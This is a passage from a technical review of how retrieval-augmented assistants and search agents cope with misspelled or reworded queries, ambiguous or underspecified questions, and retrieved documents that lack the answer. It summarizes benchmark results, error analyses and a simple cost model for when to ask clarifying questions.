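Unstable search decisions explain only part of the drop. An ordinary assistant that also used QwQ-32B but always searched still fell from 28.6 to 16.7 per cent on the same questions. Spelling errors did cause adaptive assistants to skip searches they needed, but on at most 9.4 per cent of questions. The problem also extends beyond word matching. With Contriever, a dense retriever, the combination of QwQ-32B and Search-o1 still fell from 59.2 to 45.8 per cent.

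In the study, human rewrites changed the decision about whether to search in up to 55 per cent of cases. A question counts towards this figure if either of its two rewrites changed the decision, so the average rate for a single rewrite could be anywhere from 27.5 to 55 per cent. Even the low end of that range is high, but the 55 per cent figure is not comparable with a rate measured on one rewrite per question.

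The number of searches was unstable too. With QwQ-32B and Search-o1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the number for a misspelled question differed from the original by 79 per cent on average. But all six variants produced differences of 78 to 88 per cent, including those that barely affected accuracy. The main runs used a temperature of 0.7, so much of this variation might appear even if the same question were asked again unchanged.

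### Did the human rewrites keep the meaning?

Human rewrites often lowered accuracy about as much as spelling errors did. GPT-4o mini, the one closed model in the study, fell from 27.0 to 14.6 per cent on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only from 17.0 to 16.0 per cent on SQuAD. Some of the rewrites may have changed the question's meaning, although Jang and colleagues describe them as semantically faithful. The instructions allowed "information loss, addition, or simplification", provided that the original answer still fitted. The volunteers also saw that answer, which makes it easy to overlook a missing detail. For example, if two films share a title and a volunteer leaves out the year, the rewrite has two possible answers, even though the volunteer has only one in mind.

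The rewrites were much shorter than the other variants, which suggests that such omissions were common. The rewrite of the film question described earlier is a clear failure because it asked for a person instead of a film. Jang and colleagues use this example to show how searches drift. With both versions of the question, the assistant began with nearly identical searches for the directors of the two films. By the fourth search, the assistant given the rewrite was looking for a Korean director of *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, an Ethiopian film.

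Jang and colleagues present this drift as a causal chain in which short, unusual wording alters the searches, the altered searches miss documents, and the missing documents lead to wrong answers. The correlations support some links better than others. The similarity of the searches correlates strongly with change in the documents found (−0.75), so more similar searches went with less change. Retrieval failure correlates only weakly with the loss of accuracy (−0.20), which corresponds to 4 per cent of the variance. The human results are better read as the combined effect of new wording and lost information, and the misspelled variants give a cleaner estimate of sensitivity to wording alone.

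### Style, grammar and the retriever

Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, tested more questions and more models. For each kind of change, they took 5,000 questions from each of four question sets. They used GPT-4o-mini to make questions less formal, less readable or more polite, and other software to add typos, with a 20 per cent chance for each word, or to translate the question into Afrikaans and back. Two dense retrievers, Contriever and ModernBERT Embed, each supplied the top five passages to nine models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

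The largest drop in retrieval came when Contriever received informal versions of questions from MS MARCO, a set drawn from Bing's search logs. Its Recall@5, a score for how well the top five passages cover the answer, fell by 40.41 per cent, from 0.25 to about 0.15. On the same questions, ModernBERT Embed fell by 15.55 per cent, from 0.40 to about 0.34. The choice of retriever therefore made more difference than the change in style. In the final answers, the largest relative drop came from grammatical errors, which cut the share of replies containing the reference answer by 38.86 per cent.

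Typos reduced Recall@5 by a relative 22 per cent on average with Contriever and 15 per cent with ModernBERT Embed. Polite rewording reduced it by only 6.5 per cent. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the changes lowered the performance of retrieval assistants by 22.53 per cent on average, compared with 10.78 per cent for the same models without retrieval. The larger loss suggests that retrieval errors carried through to the answers.

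Cao and colleagues discarded rewrites whose embeddings were too far from the original, then had people check a sample of 250, of which 94.67 per cent kept the original answer. If the faulty rewrites were spread evenly, they could account for most of the politeness effect but not for drops of 20 or 40 per cent. The categories also overlap. Translating one question into Afrikaans and back changed a ship's name from "HMS Blankney" to "HMS Blankey", so part of the measured effect of translated grammar comes from a misspelled name.

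Informal versions, such as "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!", were about 14 tokens (words or word fragments) longer than the originals. The added words are irrelevant to the search, but the retriever has to match them all. Similarly, Perçin and colleagues found that redundant wording hurt sparse retrievers more than dense ones. On biomedical questions, it hurt the sparse retrievers more than typos in a quarter of the words did.

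With typos, the order reversed and the sparse retrievers held up better. This is surprising because they need exact matches, but where the typos fell may explain it. In the two misspelled questions that Perçin and colleagues print, the typos are in "place" and "take", while "Cannes", "film" and "festival" are spelled correctly.

### When the error falls on a name

*Robust Multilingual RAG under Query Perturbations* (Ranjbar and Baghbani, 2026) uses an English-Persian benchmark to test what happens when an error does hit the important words. The benchmark has 120 clean questions about the year, director or Persian title of 20 films, and uses a collection of 31,564 film records. Each question has six variants, with changes such as a deleted letter, an added space, an Arabic character in place of the Persian one, or a missing question mark.

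The benchmark measures retrieval by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/r over all questions, where r is the rank of the right record. A question counts as zero if the right record is not in the top ten. The scores below are out of 100.

| Retriever | Clean questions | Changed questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 60.65 | 50.21 |
| Dense | 52.40 | 45.17 |
| Character sequences | 41.87 | 37.01 |
| Hybrid of BM25 and dense | 81.50 | 67.76 |

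The hybrid did better on changed questions than any of the other systems did on clean ones. Matching short character sequences lost the fewest points, since most of a misspelled word still matches. But a small drop can simply mean that a system was poor to begin with, and this one was too imprecise to be useful on its own.

Errors in English titles did by far the most harm. The hybrid scored 40.65 on questions with these errors, compared with an average of about 82 on the clean versions of the three question types with English titles. Changing the form or punctuation of the question had almost no effect (80.90). With only 20 films, the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop of about half is much larger than the other effects in the benchmark.

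Qwen2-7B, a small model from 2024, answered the questions using the top five records. Its accuracy fell from 84.17 to 72.08 per cent when the questions were changed. Of its 201 wrong answers to changed questions, 146 occurred because the right record was not in the top five. In another 52 cases, the right record was in the top five but not first, usually because the collection held a second record for the same film. In the remaining three cases, the right record was first.

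Results look different when the test supplies the right document. Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, built 48,322 questions from about 400 reports on finance, economics and policy. They changed characters, words or grammar, or added irrelevant information, and gave the model the correct passage each time. The query robustness score is the share of these changed questions answered correctly:

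(1/|Q′|) Σ f(φ(q′, d_gt), a),

where Q′ is the set of changed questions, φ is the answering model, d_gt is the correct document, a is the reference answer, and f is 1 for a correct reply and 0 otherwise. Zeng and colleagues report that changes to the documents were consistently more damaging than changes to the question, whatever the size of the model. This does not show that typos are harmless in a complete system, because the test removes the stage where the other studies found most of the damage.

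### Why one test found almost no effect

*RAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft retrieval system for technical support. The system uses the history of an open support case to find closed cases with the same cause and remedy. To test the effect of typos, the researchers swapped neighbouring letters in 2 per cent of words with at least five letters. The share of queries for which the system found a matching case fell by 0.11 percentage points at one stage of the case and did not change at the other. For an ordinary retriever that searches chunks of text, the share fell by 0.22 points at the former stage and rose by 0.33 points at the latter.

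| Study | Errors | Query | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Heavy misspelling, five of twelve words in one example | One sentence, needing several facts | Accuracy from 63.4 to 50.6 per cent |
| Cao and colleagues | 20 per cent chance per word | One sentence | Recall@5 down by 15 to 22 per cent (relative) |
| Perçin and colleagues | 10 or 25 per cent of words | One sentence | Fewer relevant passages found, generally fewest at 25 per cent |
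| Ranjbar and Baghbani | Small edits to an English film title | One sentence about one film | Retrieval score from about 82 to 41 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 per cent of longer words | Several messages of case history | Matching cases found, change of −0.22 to +0.33 points |

The low error rate is one reason for the difference, and query length is probably as important. The cases average 2,767 tokens, so a query made from the first 30 per cent of a case has roughly 800. An error code or product name is likely to appear several times in a query that long, so a typo in one instance leaves the others intact. A short question such as "Who wrote Dolores Claiborne?" contains the title only once.

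The task was also easier. The collection had only 826 cases, against 2.68 million passages in the version of Natural Questions that Perçin and colleagues used, and finding any one matching case among five counted as success. RAFT's hybrid retriever is a less likely explanation, because the ordinary retriever was just as stable. Both retrievers used a newer commercial embedding model, which may have helped. With so many differences at once, we can't tell how much each contributed. A test that varied the error rate and the query length separately on one collection could measure the effect of each.

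Zhang and colleagues scored only retrieval, so their result doesn't measure answer quality. It also doesn't show that long queries are robust in general, because inserting one message from an unrelated support case lowered RAFT's score by 9 to 11 points and the ordinary retriever's by 26 to 49. Irrelevant text evidently harms retrieval for long queries much more than spelling errors do.

### Speech and newer models

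Speech recognition errors are different because they are mostly real words. "Dolores Claiborne" might come out as "Dolores clay born", which a spell checker would not flag. Names are especially at risk, since they may never have appeared in the recognizer's training data. None of the studies above used speech. The closest is the English-Persian benchmark, but only 25 of its 720 variants contain sound-alike or related typing errors, too few for a separate estimate. To test a voice assistant, a tester can record people reading the seed questions and run the recordings through the product's recognizer. Comparing the assistant's results on these transcripts with its results on the correct ones isolates the effect of recognition errors.

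All the models that wrote answers in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to prepare their index and GPT-5.4 as a judge, but neither answered misspelled questions. The exact losses therefore can't be assumed to hold for the frontier models of 2026. The retrieval results are more likely to remain relevant, because a better answering model doesn't help a single-pass assistant find a passage its retriever missed.

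A search agent writes its own queries, so it could do better by correcting the user's spelling before it searches. QwQ-32B could do this with Search-o1, but its accuracy still fell by 13 points under heavy misspelling. A newer model might make better use of this ability. In the older tests, Cao and colleagues found that larger models did not always reduce the losses.

### Correcting, rewriting and searching several times

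The simplest remedy for typos is to spell-check the query before retrieval. Perçin and colleagues note that this takes extra computation and can fail on specialist terms such as "agentic", which spell checkers often flag as an error. Spell checkers can also fail on unfamiliar names, which are often the most important words in the query.

A spelling corrector can easily do more harm than good when most questions are already clean. Suppose a retriever finds the relevant passage for 65 per cent of clean questions but only 50 per cent of misspelled ones. If 100 of 1,000 questions contain a typo, the typos cause the retriever to miss 15 passages it would otherwise have found. Suppose a corrector recovers 10 of these but also changes an important name in 2 per cent of the 900 clean questions. That damages 18 questions, about 12 of which would have found their passage, for a net loss of about two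 passages. Testers should therefore run the corrector on unaltered questions as well as misspelled ones. Searching with both the original and the corrected text limits the damage from a bad correction.

Some clean-up is less risky because it does not require guessing which word the user meant. Ranjbar and Baghbani converted Arabic characters to their Persian equivalents and standardized digits and spaces in their film records. Variants with script and spacing errors scored 75.49 in retrieval, much better than those with damaged English titles. Ranjbar and Baghbani attribute this to the standardization, although they did not run the system without it.

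A language model that rewrites queries can repair more than spelling, but it has to interpret the damaged question first. Cao and colleagues tested HyDE, which drafts a hypothetical answer and searches for similar text. HyDE tended to improve results overall but left the assistants about as vulnerable to changes in wording, and so did reranking. With HyDE, a misspelled name can still lead the model to draft an answer about the wrong person.

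Another approach is to search with several phrasings and merge the ranked lists. tianpan.co's *The Query Rewriting Layer Your RAG Pipeline Skipped* (2026) describes the standard method, reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each document the score

Σ 1/(k + rank),

summed over the lists in which it appears, with k usually set to 60. Suppose a system searches with four phrasings. A passage that ranks tenth in all four lists scores 4/70, or about 0.057, while one that ranks first in a single list scores 1/61, or about 0.016. Agreement between lists thus counts for more than a high position in one of them, which removes passages that only an odd phrasing brought up.

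The same rule can discard the right passage. If three of the four phrasings repeat a wrong guess at a misspelled name, passages about the wrong person will appear in three lists and outrank the correct one. Paraphrases by one model of the same misspelled question are likely to share a wrong guess, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Using the user's original wording as one of the phrasings helps when the user spelled an unusual name correctly and the model wrongly changed it, but the other three lists may still outweigh that one. The system could give the original wording's list more weight or reserve a place in the prompt for its top result.

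## What does the assistant do with an ambiguous or incomplete question?

An ambiguous question has several right answers, depending on what the user meant. In tests published in 2026, language models and search agents usually picked one interpretation and answered that. Some of the models could flag ambiguous questions when researchers asked them to, but they also flagged many clear ones.

### Kinds of ambiguity

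Much of the research builds on AmbigQA, a 2020 question set made from real Google queries in Natural Questions. It lists every plausible answer found in a search of Wikipedia, and more than half of the questions have several. It also includes a more specific question for each reading, with only one answer.

Some of this ambiguity is hard to see. "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" has two answers, because Merry Clayton sang on the Rolling Stones' recording and Lisa Fischer sang the part on tour, but only someone who knows both facts can tell. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, suspect that even people would struggle to mark such questions as ambiguous. They also point out that AmbigQA's creators worked out the readings afterwards, so nobody knows what the people who typed the questions meant. Several later datasets, including CLAMBER, a 2024 benchmark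 for identifying and clarifying ambiguous requests, derive from AmbigQA or Natural Questions, so similar results on these datasets don't independently confirm each other.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, sort the ambiguities in AmbigQA into six types, with an "other" category for the rest.

| Type | Example | What the question leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "Who was the president?" | The year |
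| Identity | "Who is Ben Stone?" | Which of several characters with that name |
| Version | "Who played Annie?" | The film of 1982, 1999 or 2014 |
| Scope | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | A continent, a front or a single battle |
| Meaning | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" | A translation or a cultural symbol |
| Place | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" | The US or the UK broadcast |

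The time and place examples are also underspecified questions, because they omit a detail the answer depends on. When the models in Su and Cardie's study explained why a question was ambiguous, they cited a shared name more often than people did and missing scope much less often. A test made up mostly of questions with shared names, like the Georgia example, could therefore make an assistant look better at noticing ambiguity than it is.

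### Four possible replies

An assistant asked "Who played Annie?" can name one actress without comment, or name her and add that it assumes the user means the 1982 film. It can also give the actress for each film or ask which film the user means.

Guessing silently is quickest, but a user who meant another film may not notice the mistake. Stating the assumption takes only a few more words and lets an attentive user correct it. Answering every reading works well when there are only two, as with Georgia's capital, but Su and Cardie's sample of ambiguous questions averaged 4.3 readings each. Even when asked about each reading separately, the best model answered all the readings correctly for only 22 per cent of these questions, or 25 per cent with retrieved passages. A complete list of answers would therefore often contain an error. Asking the user which reading they meant avoids this, but it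 interrupts them, and they may not know either.

### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous, in two tasks. In the first, the model answered the question, and a separate model, GPT-5-nano, labelled the reply. In the second, the model read a definition of ambiguity and judged whether the question was ambiguous. The ten models were six older OpenAI models, two Claude models and two small Qwen2.5 models. The paper's main text gives the Claude version as 3.5, but one of its tables lists 4.5.

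Eight of the ten models flagged between 60 and 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions in the judging task. When the models had to answer the same questions, they almost never asked what the user meant. Seven of the ten gave an answer in more than 95 per cent of their replies. Claude Haiku asked clarifying questions most often, at 4.9 per cent, but it did so about as often when the question was clear (5.4 per cent), so its clarifying questions had little to do with ambiguity.

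Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing", but the judging results for clear questions suggest that the models know less than the phrase implies. The table shows results for five of the ten models, all without retrieved passages.

| Model | Ambiguous questions flagged | Clear questions flagged | Clarifying questions when answering ambiguous ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
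| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

A model that called every question ambiguous would catch all the ambiguous ones, so the gap between the first two columns is the useful figure. For Qwen2.5 14B the gap is 1.5 percentage points, so it could hardly tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Claude Sonnet had the widest gap of the ten models, at 24 points. Some of the "clear" questions may have a second reading that AmbigQA's creators missed, but that is unlikely to explain why GPT-4o flagged 62 per cent of them as ambiguous.

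The models rarely asked clarifying questions, but the results don't show how often they guessed without saying so. The labels separate answers, refusals and clarifying questions, so a reply that lists every reading of the question or states its assumption counts as an ordinary answer.

Retrieved passages made clarifying questions rarer still. Claude Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9 to 2.4 per cent, and Claude Sonnet's from 2.3 to 0.3. Su and Cardie suggest that models take the presence of passages as a sign that the question is answerable. In the judging task, most models also flagged ambiguity less often when given passages, but false alarms fell even more. The gap in flagging rates between ambiguous and clear questions widened for nine of the ten models, growing from 18 to 27 points for GPT-4o. The passages thus seem to have carried some information about which questions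 had several answers, though the models did not act on it by asking for clarification.

Su and Cardie attribute the lack of clarifying questions to training that rewards replies human raters find helpful, which they say teaches models to answer directly without expressing uncertainty. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. The prompt in the answering task asked for an answer, so a model that gave one may have been following instructions, while the prompt in the judging task invited the model to look for ambiguity. A proper test would compare the same model before and after training on human preferences, using the same neutral prompt. Another would check whether the reward model, which scores replies during this training, gives a sensible clarifying question a lower score than a confident guess.

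### Research questions with missing details

A deep research agent may write a whole report based on the wrong reading of an unclear question. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of their questions by collecting two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and DR Tulu, an open research agent. The junior researchers revised and resubmitted a question when the answer disappointed them. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final question added information missing from the first.

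In 45 per cent of the 176 pairs, the first question lacked a limit on its scope, such as a period or population. In 37 per cent it lacked a precise technical term, and in 33 per cent it lacked a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. Some questions lacked more than one of these. The pairs came from three people in three technical fields, so they can't be used to estimate how often users in general omit such details. Wen and colleagues used them mainly to choose which details to remove in their test, UNDERSPEC-DR.

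For the test itself, they took questions from three research benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 mini remove the scope, blur the technical terms, drop the preferences, or do all three. Two of the researchers then checked the rewrites. If q is the complete question, q_r the version with details of type r missing, a(·) the agent's answer and S(a; q) the score of answer a against the needs expressed in q, the effect of the omission is

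Δ_r = E_q[S(a(q_r); q) − S(a(q); q)],

where E_q is the average over questions. Both answers are scored against the complete question, so an agent gets little credit for a good answer to the vaguer one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the scoring. The table gives mean scores for complete questions and for those with all three types of detail missing.

| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
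|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.791 → 0.294 | 0.477 → 0.308 | 0.457 → 0.258 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.610 → 0.215 | 0.524 → 0.377 | 0.391 → 0.214 |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.840 → 0.334 | 0.438 → 0.207 | 0.431 → 0.259 |

The losses range from a quarter to almost two-thirds of the original score. Omitting only the scope or only the technical terms caused a significant drop in seven of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark. Omitting preferences caused one in four, but ResearchQA had only 27 questions with preferences to remove, which is too few to detect a small effect.

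One question was about using tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsil operation. When the question no longer mentioned the operation, DR Tulu's answer shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. An omission can also be harmless. When the rewrite replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent", the agent still discussed the original materials, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

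Citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they are attached to, did not change significantly when all three types of detail were missing. It went from 50.5 to 50.9 per cent for DR Tulu and from 70.9 to 68.8 per cent for GPT-5.4. A reader who checked the sources would therefore find them about as reliable as before, even though the report answered a different question. Wen and colleagues conclude that underspecification does not lead to more hallucination, but their evidence covers only cited claims from two agents on two of the benchmarks.

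The agents seldom mentioned that anything was missing. With all three types of detail removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13 to 18 per cent of runs, depending on the benchmark, while DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR asked in 2 per cent or fewer. In most of the remaining runs, the agents proceeded without any sign of having noticed. In three of the four conditions, agents lost more of their score when they stated an assumption than when they showed no sign of noticing. Agents may notice only the most serious omissions, so this result doesn't establish that stating an assumption makes an answer worse. Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so the test didn't measure how much asking would have helped.

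To find where the missing details came from, Wen and colleagues used the search logs to trace each word of a query to the first place it had appeared, which could be the user's question, an earlier search or a retrieved document. Words that had appeared in none of these probably came from the model's parametric knowledge, and their share usually rose when the question was vague. The agents also found more new documents for vague questions, but they did not take more of their search terms from them. Wen and colleagues propose the share of untraceable words as a warning sign that a question lacks information, which a developer could monitor without knowing what the user meant.

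### Asking partway through a search

Some ambiguities only appear after an agent has begun to search. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests these with DiscoBench, a set of 211 mainly Chinese questions that each require several steps. One question originally referred to a game by the Chinese studio Pathea Games that had won a particular prize. In the test version, the prize is replaced with "won an award", which fits both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. An agent that picks the wrong game can still find a publisher and continue, with no sign that every later step concerns the wrong company.

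The questions contain 463 such points. About a quarter are planted factual errors, and the rest leave open which entity, version or ranking the user means. Gemini 3 Flash simulates the user and supplies the missing clue if the agent asks about the right thing.

When given no hint that a question might be ambiguous, the best agent, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1 per cent of questions correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 40.8 per cent. On unambiguous versions, they scored 71.4 and 81.0 per cent respectively. Tao and colleagues then compared what nine agents did at 146 ambiguous points that all of them had reached.

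| Behaviour at the ambiguous point | Average share resolved correctly |
|---|---|
| Up to three searches, no question to the user | 56.5% |
| More than three searches, no question to the user | 51.9% |
| Search, then a question to the user | 93.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro searched and then asked at 55 per cent of these points, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 31 per cent. Tao and colleagues consider the long searches the main failure, because an agent that keeps searching has probably noticed several candidates but doesn't ask the user. They may be right, but difficult points also prompt more searches, so the gap of about five points doesn't show that extra searching does harm. The 93.4 per cent is also close to a best case, because the simulated user always has a clue that the researchers designed to resolve the ambiguity.

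Telling the agents to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary improved their detection of ambiguity more than their final answers. Averaged over ten models, the F1 score for detecting ambiguity rose from 45.3 to 64.9. This score combines the share of ambiguous points the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were justified. Final accuracy rose only from 28.6 to 33.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions with the instruction, but its accuracy fell from 39.8 to 38.9 per cent.

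An assistant can also ask too much, but DiscoBench gives only indirect evidence of this. With the reminder, agents failed to ask the right question at between 7 and 17 per cent of the points where they asked one. These failures include both needless and badly aimed questions, so the figure is an upper limit on the needless share. The limit applies only to questions as ambiguous as these, which give an agent few opportunities to ask needlessly. A fair test of over-asking also needs many clear questions.

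### How much do further questions help?

In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of asking one, two or three questions before a search. They began with 518 detailed queries based on real searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, and removed key details from each. The model under test saw only the vague version and had to ask clarifying questions. A simulated user replied using only information in the detailed query, or said "unknown" if the answer wasn't there. A rewriter, which never saw the detailed query, added the replies to the vague one, and a search agent called WebDancer answered the rewritten query.

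The score is the weighted share of key facts recovered, with half credit for partial matches:

100 × Σ w_j s_j / Σ w_j,

where w_j is the importance of fact j, from 1 to 3, and s_j is 1, 0.5 or 0. The key facts come from a single WebDancer run on the detailed query. A second run on that query might miss some of them, so 100 is not a realistic ceiling. The table compares two of the seven models.

| Questions asked | GPT-5.2: score | GPT-5.2: no usable reply | ERNIE-4.5-Turbo: score | ERNIE-4.5-Turbo: no usable reply |
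|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.4 | – | 19.4 | – |
| 1 | 26.5 | 62% | 23.5 | 68% |
| 2 | 27.1 | 38% | 26.4 | 50% |
| 3 | 26.3 | 19% | 28.3 | 39% |

All seven models scored higher with one question than with none, and higher again with two. A third question helped only some of them. Huang and colleagues call lack of information the main bottleneck, because most single questions got the reply "unknown". The GPT-5.2 results only partly support this. With three questions instead of one, the share of conversations with no usable reply fell from 62 to 19 per cent, but the score did not improve. Either the extra replies concerned unimportant details, or the rewriter and WebDancer did not use them well.

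The size of the benefit also depends on the judge. With ERNIE-4.5-Turbo, which judged the results in the table, a single question from GPT-5.2 added 7.0 points. The gain was 2.1 points with a GPT model as judge and 2.4 with a Claude model. ERNIE-4.5-Turbo also played the user and the rewriter, which may have favoured its own questions. Huang and colleagues used other judges only for single questions, so ERNIE's lead after three questions is less certain.

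Many of the wasted questions asked for a location. When the models were allowed one question, they asked about location in 14 to 50 per cent of cases, and when they asked only about location, the reply was "unknown" 75 to 87 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues call this over-asking. However, the models had to ask something, so the finding shows that they chose questions poorly, not that they asked when they didn't need to. The finding also depends on the rule for the simulated user. A real person can nearly always name their city, but the answer would not help if the city is irrelevant to what they want to know.

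### Getting a model to ask at the right time

Baan and colleagues found that six models asked for clarification or abstained on only 3 per cent of AmbigQA questions by default. Their method, belief-augmented generation, relies on the tendency of a model's answers to vary when it is uncertain. The model first answers the question ten times, then receives those answers in a new prompt and chooses how to respond. If the answers concern different readings, such as a date for the US and another for Canada, it should respond with a clarifying question. If they contradict one another about the same reading, the model probably lacks the fact and should abstain. If they agree, it should answer. After the user replies to a clarifying question, the model can repeat the process, this time choosing only between answering and abstaining.

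Two rounds of this raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 percentage points, using the best of three prompts for each model. Qwen3-14B rose from 40.1 to 63.8 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 59.1 to 69.8. These figures exclude questions on which a model abstained, so part of the gain comes from avoiding hard questions. For the Qwen models, abstention was the main source of improvement.

The method was much worse at telling whether a question was ambiguous or the model did not know the answer. Depending on the model, 55 to 64 per cent of the questions it chose to clarify were ambiguous, compared with 52 to 55 per cent of those it answered directly. For Gemini, a simpler prompt that described the three options without showing the sampled answers did better, with 77 per cent. The sampled answers can mislead because a model may invent an ambiguity to explain its contradictions. For example,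 when the answers named different actors for one role, some models assumed that a film had several adaptations when it had only one.

Baan and colleagues tested the models without retrieval, and the models often lacked the facts they needed. For this reason, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose only from 33.1 to 33.7 per cent even when they gave it a question with only one reading. A retrieval assistant could look up the missing facts, so clarification might help it more. The method would also require more computation, since the assistant would have to produce ten answers from the documents before replying.

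Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour, avoids that repeated computation and is practical for small models. Baan and colleagues describe earlier work that trained models on questions the models themselves treated as ambiguous, and other work that used clarifying questions a second model wrote after comparing sampled answers. They suggest producing training examples with belief-augmented generation, so that the trained model needs only one pass per question. Wen and colleagues expect suitable examples for research agents to be hard to obtain, because each must combine a long search with the right question at the right point.

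### When is a question worth asking?

A simple calculation shows what the assistant has to weigh. Suppose a right answer is worth +1 to the user and a wrong one −1. The likeliest reading has probability p, and a clarifying question costs the user c in time and annoyance. If the assistant always answers correctly once it knows the reading, then

value of guessing = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

value of asking = 1 − c.

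Asking is better when 1 − c is greater than 2p − 1, that is, when c < 2(1 − p).

| Probability of the likeliest reading | Value of guessing | Value of asking at c = 0.2 | Highest cost worth paying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Guess |

With this penalty, the two options are equally good when p is 0.9. Most people who ask when Christmas is mean 25 December, so an assistant should just give that date, even though some churches celebrate on 7 January.

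The formula assumes that asking always gets a usable reply. If the reply is usable only with probability r, and the assistant otherwise falls back on its best guess, the condition for asking becomes c < 2r(1 − p). In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2's single question got a usable reply 38 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30 per cent. With p = 0.7, the highest c at which asking is worthwhile falls from 0.6 to 0.23 for GPT-5.2 and to 0.18 for Gemini. At c = 0.2, GPT-5.2 should therefore still ask, but Gemini should guess.

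The penalty for a wrong answer can also differ from 1. If it is w, asking is better when c < (1 + w)(1 − p). Stating an assumption lowers w, because the user can spot and correct the mistake. With w = 0.3 and c = 0.2, guessing is better once p exceeds about 0.85. A long report on the wrong subject raises w. With w = 4 and the same c, the assistant should ask even at p = 0.95. If there are only two readings and the assistant knows both answers, giving both is worth 1 minus the small effort of reading an extra sentence, which is usually better than asking.

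Under the same payoffs, over-flagging can remove most of the benefit of asking. Suppose 30 per cent of questions are ambiguous with p = 0.7, the rest are clear, and c is 0.2. An assistant that never asks scores 0.82 on average, and one that asks about exactly the ambiguous questions scores 0.94. If an assistant asked whenever GPT-4o flagged a question in Su and Cardie's judging task, it would catch 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions but also interrupt users on 62 per cent of the clear ones. Its average would be 0.83, barely better than never asking. If it instead used the flags GPT-4o gave after reading the retrieved passages, its average would be 0.84.

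The hardest of these numbers to find is p. A developer could sample ten answers and count how many follow each reading, but this measures which reading the model answers most often, and users may more often mean another. Baan and colleagues suspect that some models are so biased towards one reading that they answer it even when the question specifies a different one. Records of how users rephrase a question after a disappointing answer, like those Wen and colleagues collected, are better evidence of what people meant, although they miss users who gave up or never noticed the mistake.

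## What does the assistant do when the documents lack the answer?

When the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, language models sometimes abstain, but in published tests they have often given a wrong answer instead. If the information is simply missing, a short instruction to answer only from the documents prevents many of these errors. Nearly all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for the newest ones.

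### Sufficient context

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) formally define a question as having sufficient context if and only if there is a plausible answer to it given the information in the retrieved text. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, so the answer to a question about someone's birthplace must be a place.

Text can be relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question that assumes the web's "404" error code is named after a room 404 and asks which laboratory the room was in. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one explaining that a 404 error means the server can't find a page is relevant but does not answer the question.

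The definition allows the assistant to combine facts, but not to invent a link between them. If the question is where Bob was born, text that gives only his mother's birthplace is insufficient. Text that says his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York is sufficient. Inconclusive or contradictory text counts as insufficient. False text can be sufficient because the definition doesn't require A′ to be true, so a tester can label a context without knowing the right answer.

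Context can be insufficient for several reasons, which call for different replies.

| Where the answer is | Example | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| In the collection, but the retriever missed it | The passage about CERN ranks twelfth and the assistant reads only five | Another search |
| Known, but not in the collection | A customer asks a shop's help bot about another shop's returns policy | A statement that the documents don't cover this, ideally with a place to look |
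| Unknown to anyone | "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" | An explanation that nobody can know yet |

The sufficiency label is the same in all three rows. To find out whether the assistant should have searched again, the tester must also check whether the collection contains the answer.

### An early test of refusal

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced a benchmark called RGB in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. One part tests negative rejection, which means declining to answer when none of the documents help. They wrote questions, half in English and half in Chinese, from recent news so that the models were unlikely to know the answers from training. They searched the web for each question and sorted the text they found by whether it contained the answer. For the negative rejection test, they gave the models only text without the answer.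 For example, a question about the winner of the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature might come with reports about the 2021 winner.

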